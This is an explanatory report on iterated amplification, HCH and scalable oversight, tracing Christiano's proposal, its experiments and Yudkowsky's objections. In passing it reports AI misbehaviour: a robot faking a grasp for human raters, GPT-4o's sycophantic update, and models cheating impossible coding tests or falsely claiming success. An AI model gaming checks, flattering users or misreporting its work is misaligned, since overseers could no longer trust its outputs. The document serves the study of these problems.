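# From Iterated Amplification and Factored Cognition to Task Decomposition in Language Models

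## The problem of training models on work people cannot check

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too hard for any person to perform or judge. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, developed it with several colleagues between 2016 and 2018, first in essays and later at OpenAI. A person splits a hard task into easier parts, copies of the AI system work on the parts, and the person combines the results. The system then learns to produce the combined answer on its own. The method relies on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done in many small, mostly independent steps, each with limited context.

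Language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, now do much of their work in pieces too. Developers have had them summarize books a passage at a time, write out intermediate steps before an answer, and run as agents that hand subtasks to copies of themselves. Some of these methods derive from Christiano's proposal, while others only resemble it. Christiano also wanted AI systems to keep doing what people want even after people can no longer check the work, which splitting a task does not ensure by itself.

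### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers to improve the model's output, which requires a way to tell better output from worse. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the post that announced the method, calls this the training signal. Machine-learning theory usually takes the signal as given. In practice, it comes from an automatic score, people demonstrating the task, or people judging attempts at it.

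An automatic score takes the least human effort of these. A program can count the points in a game of Go, or test whether a list of numbers is in order, millions of times with nobody watching. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives such a score as its reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Automatic checks can verify work well beyond what people can read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that mathematicians cannot follow the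 argument. Yet the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof within a day. They could do so because mathematicians had already stated the hypothesis exactly in Lean, and few other tasks come with such a statement.

When no program can score a task, a person can demonstrate it and the model can learn to copy them. This is called imitation learning, and it only works for tasks people can do themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours, which nobody can steer through the right movements.

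Their alternative was to ask people for comparisons. Someone who cannot perform a backflip, or write down a formula for one, can still see which of two attempts looks more like one. In the experiments people watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. It assigns a number to each moment of behaviour; write R(A) for the total over clip A. Christiano and colleagues assume that the person prefers A to B with probability

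e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

so that only the difference between the totals matters. Equal totals mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. They also allow a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people slip even on easy pairs. Training fits the reward model to the recorded choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the robot's controller to collect as much predicted reward as it can. Both go on at once, with people comparing fresh clips as the behaviour changes, because a controller left alone with a fixed reward model tends to find its weak spots.

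With this approach, a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip. The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the picture to help people judge depth, but in general comparisons reward whatever looks right to the person comparing.

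Developers of today's language models combine all of these signals. They begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and the writing itself provides the signal. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order for ChatGPT as fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt (the text it is given to respond to) and several reward signals rate the answer. When those signals come from a reward model fitted to people's judgements, the procedure is called learning from human feedback. This report also refers to a model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once, including the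 prompt and whatever it has written so far.

### A task with no usable signal

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which set out iterated amplification formally, discusses how one might train a system to compare two designs for a city's public transit. No program can score the system's answer. The system could learn to imitate human judgments, but those may be far from the best ones. People could instead compare two analyses of the designs, but someone who cannot tell which design is better has little hope of telling which long analysis is right. Real-world results would eventually provide an answer, but each new data point would take ten years.

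Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call such tasks "beyond human scale", and include economic policy and the security of a large computer network among them. A person comparing transit designs can still name smaller questions that would help, such as how useful each design is, what it costs, and what could go wrong with it. Usefulness breaks down further into the routes and groups of riders that each design serves, its capacity at the bottlenecks, and how often it will be out of service. Cost breaks down into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the planner can estimate construction costs from comparable projects. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much present cost to accept for a distant benefit, and Christiano and colleagues wanted the system to learn those judgements along with the facts. The split does not have to be efficient, as long as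 the answers to the smaller questions help at all.

A developer in a hurry would take the easier option of training on a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually correlates with what matters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose success ordinarily rises with the amount of bleach it uses. A robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The correlation holds among ordinary ways of cleaning an office, but optimisation also searches through other behaviours and keeps whichever scores highest. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

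The 2018 paper applies the law to people. Users' reported satisfaction is easy to collect and tracks long-term benefit to society fairly well, but a system trained hard to maximise it might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A mild version of this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using among other things a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It blamed several changes in combination, so the clicks were probably not the whole cause. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well because they liked the model, and the trial therefore missed that the update had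 made it too eager to please.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two kinds of task that lack clear criteria. People can judge some reliably, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically flawed, so approval is no evidence of correctness. Training for approval on this second kind removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The paper cites results for two then-current models on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could detect these faults because they knew that no honest solution existed, but nobody has comparable knowledge when checking a transit plan.

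### Capable systems, aligned systems and scalable oversight

An AI system may produce a bad transit analysis because it forecasts ridership poorly, which is a lack of capability. It may also forecast well but distort the numbers because reviewers preferred optimistic reports during training. That is a failure of alignment, which Christiano defined in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI system trying to do what you want it to do. Making the system more capable fixes poor forecasting but can make misalignment harder to detect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's research plan (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), draws a similar distinction between mistakes and misalignment. In its examples, an agent that burns out a power line because it had no information about overdue maintenance has made a mistake, while one that gives persuasive answers it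 "knows" to be false is misaligned.

Scalable oversight refers to ways people might give accurate training signals on work they cannot judge unaided. The term originally had a narrower meaning. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with work that took too long to check routinely. A user could inspect an office for hours to find out how well a robot had cleaned it, but could not do so for every training example. They suggested letting the system see its true reward only occasionally and learn which easily observed signs predict it, such as visible dirt on the floor. The 2022 definition by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covers systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. If they do, people cannot reliably judge the work unaided, however long they spend on it. For Shah and colleagues,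 the ideal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect.

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for getting closer to that ideal. In debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. It is unsettled whether either method works on the hardest judgements. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will also require judgements on which experts disagree, so splitting a question helps only if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Better training signals also make systems more capable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developers could use scalable oversight to push capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor.

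### A proposal older than the models it now describes

The 2018 paper calls its learner X, and X could be nearly anything that learns from a training signal. In the experiments it was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but it had no pretraining and started by answering at random. It read strings built from a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols and learned five toy tasks, one of which was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program stood in for the person who splits the questions, and the paper acknowledges that its results provide no evidence about whether people can split real ones. It mentions language models only in passing, as something researchers might need in order to imitate that person on realistic tasks.

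A learner of this kind has to get everything from training. Christiano and colleagues intended X to learn its goal and its competence together, from the way a person divides questions and combines answers. A modern language model acquires much of its competence in pretraining, and after fine-tuning it will split up a task when prompted to. Splitting tasks can then make the model more useful without shaping its goals.

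The main dates are these:

- **January 2016:** Christiano describes HCH, an idealised process in which a person answers questions with the help of perfect copies of themselves, who have the same help.
- **June 2016:** Amodei and colleagues list scalable oversight among five practical safety problems.
- **June 2017:** OpenAI and DeepMind train simulated robots from human comparisons.
- **October 2018:** OpenAI publishes iterated amplification with its toy experiments.
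- **2018–2019:** Ought, a research non-profit, tests factored cognition with human participants.
- **2021:** OpenAI trains a model to summarize whole books piece by piece.
- **2022:** Google researchers popularise chain of thought, in which a model writes out steps before its answer.
- **2023:** OpenAI researchers find that supervising the steps of a mathematical solution can beat supervising only its result.
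- **2025:** Agents that delegate to copies of themselves come into wide use.
- **2026:** *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) names decomposition as the common basis of iterated amplification, factored cognition and recursive summarization.

The common basis is easy to see, but there is little record of the original method being tested or used. In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* still listed iterated amplification among techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. A year later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. It remains unclear whether the field carried out the 2018 proposal or adopted only its outward form.

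## How iterated amplification works, and what HCH is

*Humans Consulting HCH* describes the ideal that iterated amplification tries to approximate. Christiano published the post on 29 January 2016, nearly three years before the 2018 paper, and later reposted it under the username paulfchristiano (2018). In the post, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

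### How the copies get anything done

If Hugh passes every question straight to the machine, his copies will do the same and nobody will ever do any work. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, described a strategy that does finish, in which Hugh answers whatever he can alone and splits up everything else. Suppose he can't prove a mathematical conjecture but sees that he could if he had lemmas A, B and C. He sends each lemma to a separate copy. The copy working on A may need smaller results first and send those on in turn. Eventually some copies receive problems they can solve unaided, and they pass the proofs back up. A copy can also report that it made no progress. The strategy is wasteful, since different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it.

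The strategy works because each question is smaller than the one it came from. When questions do not shrink, more than one set of answers may fit the definition of HCH. Another commenter, cousin_it, imagined an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it. If every copy gives that answer, every copy is imitating Hugh correctly, so the definition is satisfied. paulfchristiano agreed that bad solutions of this kind can exist and that someone would have to rule them out.

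The same commenter asked what a limited version could achieve, with ten levels of people who each have one day and can ask ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion people, who together do roughly three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was about enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Both were guessing, and Ought later ran experiments to try to find out how much thinking can be divided up this way.

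Christiano's estimate assumed that the copies could pass one another pointers, which are short labels that stand for other messages or other copies. In weak HCH, the version in the 2016 post, every question and answer is plain text that one person has to read or write in full. Strong HCH, a later extension, allows messages to contain pointers and lets a person hold a dialogue with a copy instead of asking a single question. A person can then send someone a whole archive by its label, without reading any of it, and the recipient can open the parts that matter.

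Nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh, so Christiano also defined versions of HCH that someone could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCH^P is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCH^P, so P both predicts the person and provides the person's help. Asking P to predict the true HCH would give better answers but is harder to set up. For a reinforcement-learning algorithm A, max-HCH^A is the answer A produces when it optimises for the highest rating from a person who can consult max-HCH^A. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the post, compares this with having A maximise the rating that HCH itself would give. Christiano thought using HCH's ratings was much more likely to lead to good actions, but nobody could supply those ratings for training. A third version of HCH takes its answers from the prices in a prediction market.

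None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH^A could probably match the ability of its learner, but that the other two probably could not match the ability of their components. He also thought that a guarded person, who refuses to act on suspicious answers, would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

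### Three readings of the definition

*Epistemology of HCH* sorts the ways people have used HCH into three readings. One treats HCH as an ideal of good judgement. An earlier post by Christiano defined his considered judgement about a question as whatever he would conclude after working on it for a few days with all his normal tools and an oracle. The oracle would answer any further question with his considered judgement about that question. Nobody can observe such judgements, so the definition can only be tested against people's intuitions, for instance that a considered judgement should draw on several perspectives and should not change without new information.

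HCH might give useful information without being a system that answers questions. This possibility comes from an argument Joe Collman made about debate. Suppose Hugh is altruistic and someone asks him a narrow question. He may decide that explaining how to cure a cancer would do more good, and explain that instead.

HCH can also serve as an intermediate step between a philosophical definition and a design. *Epistemology of HCH* compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, which defines what people truly want as what they would want if they had all the facts, enough time and full insight into their own biases. That definition gives an engineer a target but doesn't suggest what to build. HCH specifies a structure of questions and copies, so an engineer can ask how closely a real system could approximate it and what that would take. Anyone who reads HCH this way assumes that its answers are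 worth having.

The remaining reading treats HCH as a model of computation, with a computer program in Hugh's place. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes that the program can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It also assumes that training works perfectly. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proves that weak HCH can then solve every problem that a computer could solve in exponential time. To learn the state of a long computation at step 1,000,000, a copy asks about the state at step 999,999 and about the neighbouring symbols in memory, then works out one step itself. The computation may have far more steps than anyone could carry out, but the number of any one step still fits on a line of text. Strong HCH can solve every yes-or-no problem that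 a computer could settle given unlimited time, because pointers remove the limit on how much information a message can carry.

These results have little bearing on people. A commenter on the first proof pointed out that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with size, whereas people have fixed limits. He could solve a tiny instance of a problem from a hard class, but could not multiply a trillion numbers, which counts as an easy problem. Another commenter concluded that if no physical machine can behave like the perfectly trained system in the proofs, safety arguments that assume perfect training may not apply to anything people build.

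### The 2018 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues train a model, X, to predict what a person, H, would say after consulting X, so their algorithm is in effect a way to train HCH^P. They use Amplify^H(X) to denote the composite system of H and several copies of X working together.

To answer a question Q, H first thinks of a subquestion Q1 that would help. A copy of X returns an answer, A1. After seeing A1, H chooses the next subquestion, and continues in this way before writing a final answer A. The system stores the whole exchange as a transcript:

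(Q, Q1, A1, Q2, A2, ..., A)

The copies of X can work one after another, so a later subquestion can depend on earlier answers. Each copy receives only its own subquestion and any background material common to all the questions.

Training X this way takes a great many answers, far more than a person could help to write. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second model, H', which learns to imitate H. It predicts which subquestion H would ask next, and what H would finally answer. H' has only to learn how to split questions and combine answers, so the authors expected it to need much less data than X would need to learn the whole task from examples. Four processes then run at the same time:

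1. The system draws a question, H answers it with the help of X, and the system records the transcript.
2. H' trains on the transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. The system draws many more questions, and H' answers them with the help of X. The system keeps each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs, learning to give the final answer from the question alone.

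Steps 1 and 3 are amplification, and step 4 is distillation. H has to contribute transcripts throughout, because X's answers change as X improves and H' must learn how H responds to the new answers.

At the start X answers at random, so H gets useless replies and can handle only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. OpenAI described the same progression for network security. A person can judge whether one line of a log file looks suspicious, and can split the task of defending a network into considering attacks on its servers, attacks on its routers, and how the two might interact. Many judgements on small tasks like these together provide the training signal for the large one.

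Iterated amplification only works if Amplify^H(X) does better than X alone, though even a 10% gain from ten copies gives X something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues also expected copies of X to be easier to coordinate than human coworkers, because the copies have no careers or office politics.

H does not need to see all the material that a question is about. A question about the risks in a hundred-page design can break down into questions about sections, then paragraphs, then single facts. In the experiments, X read the full set of facts for each problem, while H and H' saw only questions and answers. H could also ask what the paper calls primitive questions, such as whether two points in a network are connected. These were always answered correctly and immediately, without using X.

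### Permutation powering by hand

One of the paper's tasks is small enough to follow on paper. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. Take this permutation σ of six numbers:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Applying σ twice to 1 gives σ²(1) = σ(4) = 2. The task is to find σ^k(x), the result of applying the rule k times, for k up to 63. H may look up a single application of σ as a primitive question. For anything more, H uses one rule for even powers and another for odd powers:

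σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Suppose the question is σ^5(1). Five is odd, so H needs σ² twice and then σ once. H asks X for σ²(1) and receives 2, asks X for σ²(2) and receives 3, then looks up σ(3) and gets 5. The transcript contains the question, those three subquestions with their answers, and the final answer 5. Following the table one step at a time from 1 gives 4, 2, 6, 3 and then 5, which confirms the answer.

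X trains on the pair "σ^5(1), 5" and on many others like it, with different starting numbers and permutations. Once X can answer fifth powers directly, H can use those answers to find tenth powers, without needing to know how X found them. To find σ^10(1), H asks X for σ^5(1) and gets 5, then asks for σ^5(5) and gets 3, so H answers 3.

H can work out squares and cubes from lookups alone. With X's help on those, H can reach powers 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and each further round doubles the range until it covers everything up to 63. Errors carry over from one level to the next. If X gets 99% of fifth powers right and its mistakes are independent, a tenth power built from two of them is right about 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues observed this pattern in training, where the composite system was always somewhat more accurate than X on the same questions and slightly less accurate than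 X was on questions one level easier.

The splitting rule saves no effort if H splits every subquestion until only lookups remain. Working out a 63rd power this way takes 63 lookups, the same as following the table 63 times. The savings come from distillation, because X learns to answer each subquestion without splitting it.

Training never builds the full tree, because each round splits a question only once and X answers the parts directly. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as a by-product of training that they discard, and they expected X to solve problems in ways that generally would not mirror it. They considered this an advantage, because solving the parts of a problem separately can be far less efficient than considering it as a whole. HCH therefore describes the answers X should give but not how X reaches them, and a reviewer who doubts an answer has no record of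 subquestions to inspect.

### What the experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five tasks, with a hand-written program as H. The table summarizes how each task was split and gives the number of times the system called that program.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of variable x? | Look up x's definition, ask for the values of the variables in it, and combine them | 6,000 |
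| Permutation powering | What is σ^k(x)? | Ask for the power half as large, twice | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of a function add up to over all strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains point x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |
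| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

X learned all five tasks. The researchers compared it with the same kind of model trained by ordinary supervised learning, on questions paired with their correct answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of these pairs. Iterated amplification needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 queries in the table and no correct answers to the hard questions. At worst, it learned modestly more slowly than supervised learning.

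Amplification reduced the need for outside help, but X still trained on a very large number of examples, which the system generated itself. Producing one answer meant running X and H' between three and ten times, and X then trained on that answer about ten times before the system dropped it. Producing an answer therefore took about as much computation as learning from it, which roughly doubled the computation per question.

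In the shortest-path task, a subquestion can help even if it is no smaller than the original question. To find the first point on the way from x to y, H asks X that same question and gets a candidate. H then gets a second candidate by asking X again or picking a random neighbour of x. If only one candidate is next to x, H returns it. If both are, H asks X about distances and returns the one closer to y. A model that guesses at random can improve this way, because comparing two guesses tends to beat making one. But the question is circular, so HCH may have more than one solution. Training found a good one in this experiment, where H could check basic facts about the network, but it may not do so in general.

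The paper lists three simplifications besides using a program in place of a person. First, all five tasks had correct answers that a computer could work out, which made results easy to measure, whereas the method is meant for tasks where nobody has such answers. Second, X learned by copying the composite system's answers, but the authors suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from that system and train X to maximise it. Third, the experiments started with a suitable range of practice questions. X has to practise every kind of subquestion that H might ask as well as the questions people care about, and on a realistic task the designer would have to work out what to include.

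OpenAI said it had not yet used a real person as H because of the complications involved, but that it planned to. It presented the work as a preliminary idea. The experiments support the narrow conclusion that a model can learn from its own assisted answers without training becoming unstable, at least when H never makes a mistake.

### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

A year before Christiano and colleagues' work, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced a loop of this kind, called expert iteration, and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The system has a fast apprentice, a neural network that picks a move without searching ahead, and a slow expert, a search program that plays out thousands of continuations from a position and favours the moves that tend to win.

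In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions. The expert searches from each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the expert's next searches towards promising moves, so the expert becomes stronger and the next apprentice has a better player to imitate.

Anthony and colleagues measured how much one round of guidance helps. They first trained a network to imitate an unguided search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move. The network played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they used the network to guide the search, the guided version beat the unguided one in 97% of games. The guided search ran at half the speed, but doubling the unguided search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original unguided search. The final system, which started with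 no examples of good play, defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

AlphaGo Zero used the same method for Go. According to DeepMind (2017), it learned entirely from games against itself, so human knowledge no longer limited how well it could play.

X corresponds to the apprentice in this scheme and Amplify^H(X) to the expert. In both methods, a slow process that uses the model produces better answers than the model alone, and the model learns to give those answers quickly. But in Hex, the rules determine who wins each simulated game, and the search adds up the wins and losses to decide which moves are good. If the apprentice overrates a move, losses in the simulated games that follow it can correct the mistake.

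No score shows which transit system a city should build. The only standard for a good answer comes from which subquestions H asks and how H weighs the replies. According to OpenAI, expert iteration strengthens an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from nothing. Iterated amplification can therefore be used on tasks with no score, but no final result will expose a mistake that H keeps making. Christiano's hope that a well-meaning H leads to a well-meaning X depends on a separate argument about what each round preserves.

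### The five conditions

The loop alone does not identify iterated amplification, since a Go program can have it too. Christiano and colleagues never number the features of their method, but five conditions follow from their description:

1. The hard task has no outside reward or answer key.
2. Human judgement decides how to split a question and how to combine the answers.
3. Copies of the current model answer the parts.
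4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly.
5. The cycle repeats until the model can handle tasks beyond unaided human ability.

AlphaGo Zero meets the last three conditions, if we count the network's evaluation of each position in a search as an answer to part of the problem. It fails the first two because the rules of Go supply the reward and a search algorithm does the splitting. A company that prompts a language model to divide up a report and has copies of the same model write the sections meets the third condition. Unless it then trains the model on the finished reports, it has amplification without distillation, and the next report will take as much work as the last.

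The 2018 experiments did not meet all five conditions either. X trained without an answer key, although the researchers had one and used it to measure how well X had learned. Copies of X answered the parts, and over many rounds X learned to give the combined answers. But a program replaced human judgement, and ordinary supervised learning could solve every task. A full test would have a person as H and a task that no other training method could handle, and Christiano and colleagues left that to future work.

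## The claim that amplification preserves alignment

The five conditions describe how X learns. They leave open what X will be trying to do once it is more capable than the people who train it. Christiano's reason for optimism has the form of an induction, in which a property holds for a first case, passes from each case to the next, and so holds for all of them. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the scheme in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018). If Xₙ is the model after n rounds of training, the argument runs as follows:

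1. **Start:** X₀ is aligned with H, the person who oversees it.
2. **Amplification:** if Xₙ is aligned, so is the team that H forms with many copies of Xₙ.
3. **Distillation:** if that team is aligned, so is Xₙ₊₁, which learns to reproduce the team's answers.
4. **Conclusion:** every later model is aligned, however capable it becomes.

Cotra's example is a personal assistant. H trains X₀ by imitation to do the job as H would. H then assigns the client's meeting schedule, the lunch order and the client's budget to separate copies of X₀, and makes better decisions with their help than H could alone. Each copy still acts as a human assistant would, so Cotra hopes that the team keeps H's values.

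Cotra presents the scheme as a way to keep the safety of imitation while going beyond human ability. Each distillation uses only cautious training methods, such as imitation, and the gains in ability come from teamwork.

### Trying, succeeding and winning at Go

"Aligned" here means trying to do what the overseer wants, which is how Christiano used the word in the AXRP interview. An assistant who buys apples because they think the overseer likes apples is aligned even if the overseer prefers oranges.

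This definition makes the first premise easier to satisfy, but it allows an aligned assistant to make any kind of honest mistake, including building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. H and the copies of Xₙ have the job of producing Xₙ₊₁, so a mistake of that kind would break the induction even if no one meant harm. The induction therefore requires every team to be both well-intentioned and competent at this one job.

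*A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) distinguishes a Go program's intent from its ability. People usually judge such programs only by how often they win, which obscures this difference. A program that is trying to win but loses to moderately skilled players is aligned but weak. If a program instead rates board positions more or less arbitrarily and uses a powerful search to steer games towards the positions it rates highly, it is capable but badly aligned.

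AlphaGo Zero has a mild form of the same fault. When it overrates a bad position, its search favors moves that lead there, though further search also corrects the rating. Search therefore improves both the program's aim and its play, while distillation makes both slightly worse because it only approximates the search. AlexMennen concludes that some loss of alignment during distillation is acceptable in Christiano's scheme, as long as the next round of amplification reverses it.

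Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that the comparison carries over. His *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky attributed AlphaGo's alignment to its exact formula for determining who has won. He imagined a Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a new network to jump straight to the state that the old one reaches after 100 steps, runs the new network for longer, and repeats this. With no outside score, the network can become only as good as its own judgement would be if it ran forever. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long. He didn't find this a strong objection because he expected people to eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had only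 a short time.

### Whether a model can copy a person well enough

An exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person, and Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in the scheme. Training a program for results doesn't give the same assurance. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation would have hidden behaviors only if the person had them too.

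But imitating someone exactly can be harder than outdoing them. Yudkowsky argues that it would be easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, than one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. Similarly, a person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By this reasoning, a perfect imitator of people would already be superintelligent, and its developers would have to trust it before they had a method for making it trustworthy.

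The safety of an inexact imitation depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would mostly trust a copy of Christiano known to differ from him only in having an IQ five points lower. A copy that merely passes for human could differ from a human in any way that human examiners fail to notice.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said he was not relying on it. He expected the imitations to make many mistakes, and wanted training to ensure that a less capable copy would be less useful but no less aligned. That would require a smarter overseer with some insight into the weaker model's reasoning, and ways to find or rule out the situations in which a model behaves worst. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

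X₀ therefore has to be safe but does not have to be very capable. Cotra assumes it has nearly human-level ability. A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* called this misleading and cited a discussion in which Christiano said he would probably correct it. Yudkowsky understood the plan to mean that the early models would be less intelligent than an average person. A weaker X₀ is easier to build, but it leaves more of the work to the team.

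### The clerks

A system made of aligned parts is not always aligned. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible replies. If the room as a whole can understand something that the man does not, he cannot make the replies reflect his own wishes. Christiano had described people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and argued that when good people operate a computer by hand, their goodness does not pass into the program they run.

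Suppose that a city transport office employs 10,000 clerks. Each receives a slip with some numbers, looks them up in a rulebook, writes the result on a new slip and sends it to the desk that the rulebook names. All of the clerks are honest and want the buses to serve everybody. Without knowing it, they are running a program that searches for the timetable that will draw the fewest complaints. The program cuts the routes whose passengers never complain, such as recent immigrants who don't know where to write. Neither the clerks nor the planner who asked for a good timetable would endorse this one.

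Every clerk is trying to do what the planner wants, so the first premise holds. The amplification premise fails, because the office as a whole is pursuing something else. Letting clerks refuse a slip doesn't help, since no single slip looks wrong. Accurate distillation then makes things worse, because a model trained on the planner's questions and the office's final answers will learn to produce the bad timetable directly, leaving no slips to inspect.

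Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation together, but he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. He thought that misalignment comes from some process in the system that searches hard for the wrong thing, and that amplification works only if the team can become more capable without such a process. In the transport office, that process came with the rulebook. In iterated amplification, H and the copies write their own subquestions, so they could decline to run a search they don't understand. They could also divide up the work of examining it, which Christiano hoped would expose a program with harmful aims.

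A commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* accused Christiano of wilful blindness, arguing that even ordinary employees have reasons to act against their employers' interests. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove such pressures and had not claimed to have done so. He named three that concerned him: optimisation that people do deliberately to stay competitive, ideas that spread among the copies because they are good at spreading, and harmful scheming that sometimes arises in the behaviour of the person the copies imitate.

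Another commenter compared the scheme to a company. Companies achieve things that no employee could, and they stray only moderately from their purpose because executives have a rough view of the whole. No one among the clerks has such a view. Their case disproves the claim that any team of well-meaning members is well-meaning, but a team may still be well-meaning if whoever asks each question understands what the answer is for. A team that asks only such questions may be safe, but it may also be unable to do the work.

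### Many short lives and one long one

Yudkowsky proposed a test of amplification. Each copy of an agent begins the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stops for good. He asked how a long series of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about curvature without writing out every second derivative. He chose this method because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for an engineer to use it. He expected that the copies could succeed only by following the steps of a program that none of them understood.

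The more general question is whether HCH can match one person who thinks for a very long time. It plausibly can for a decision such as where to buy a house. Instead of spending years visiting neighbourhoods in hundreds of cities, the buyer could have one copy research a single neighbourhood's safety and another research its prices. Other copies would combine the findings for each neighbourhood, compare neighbourhoods in pairs, and pass the best one up to the buyer.

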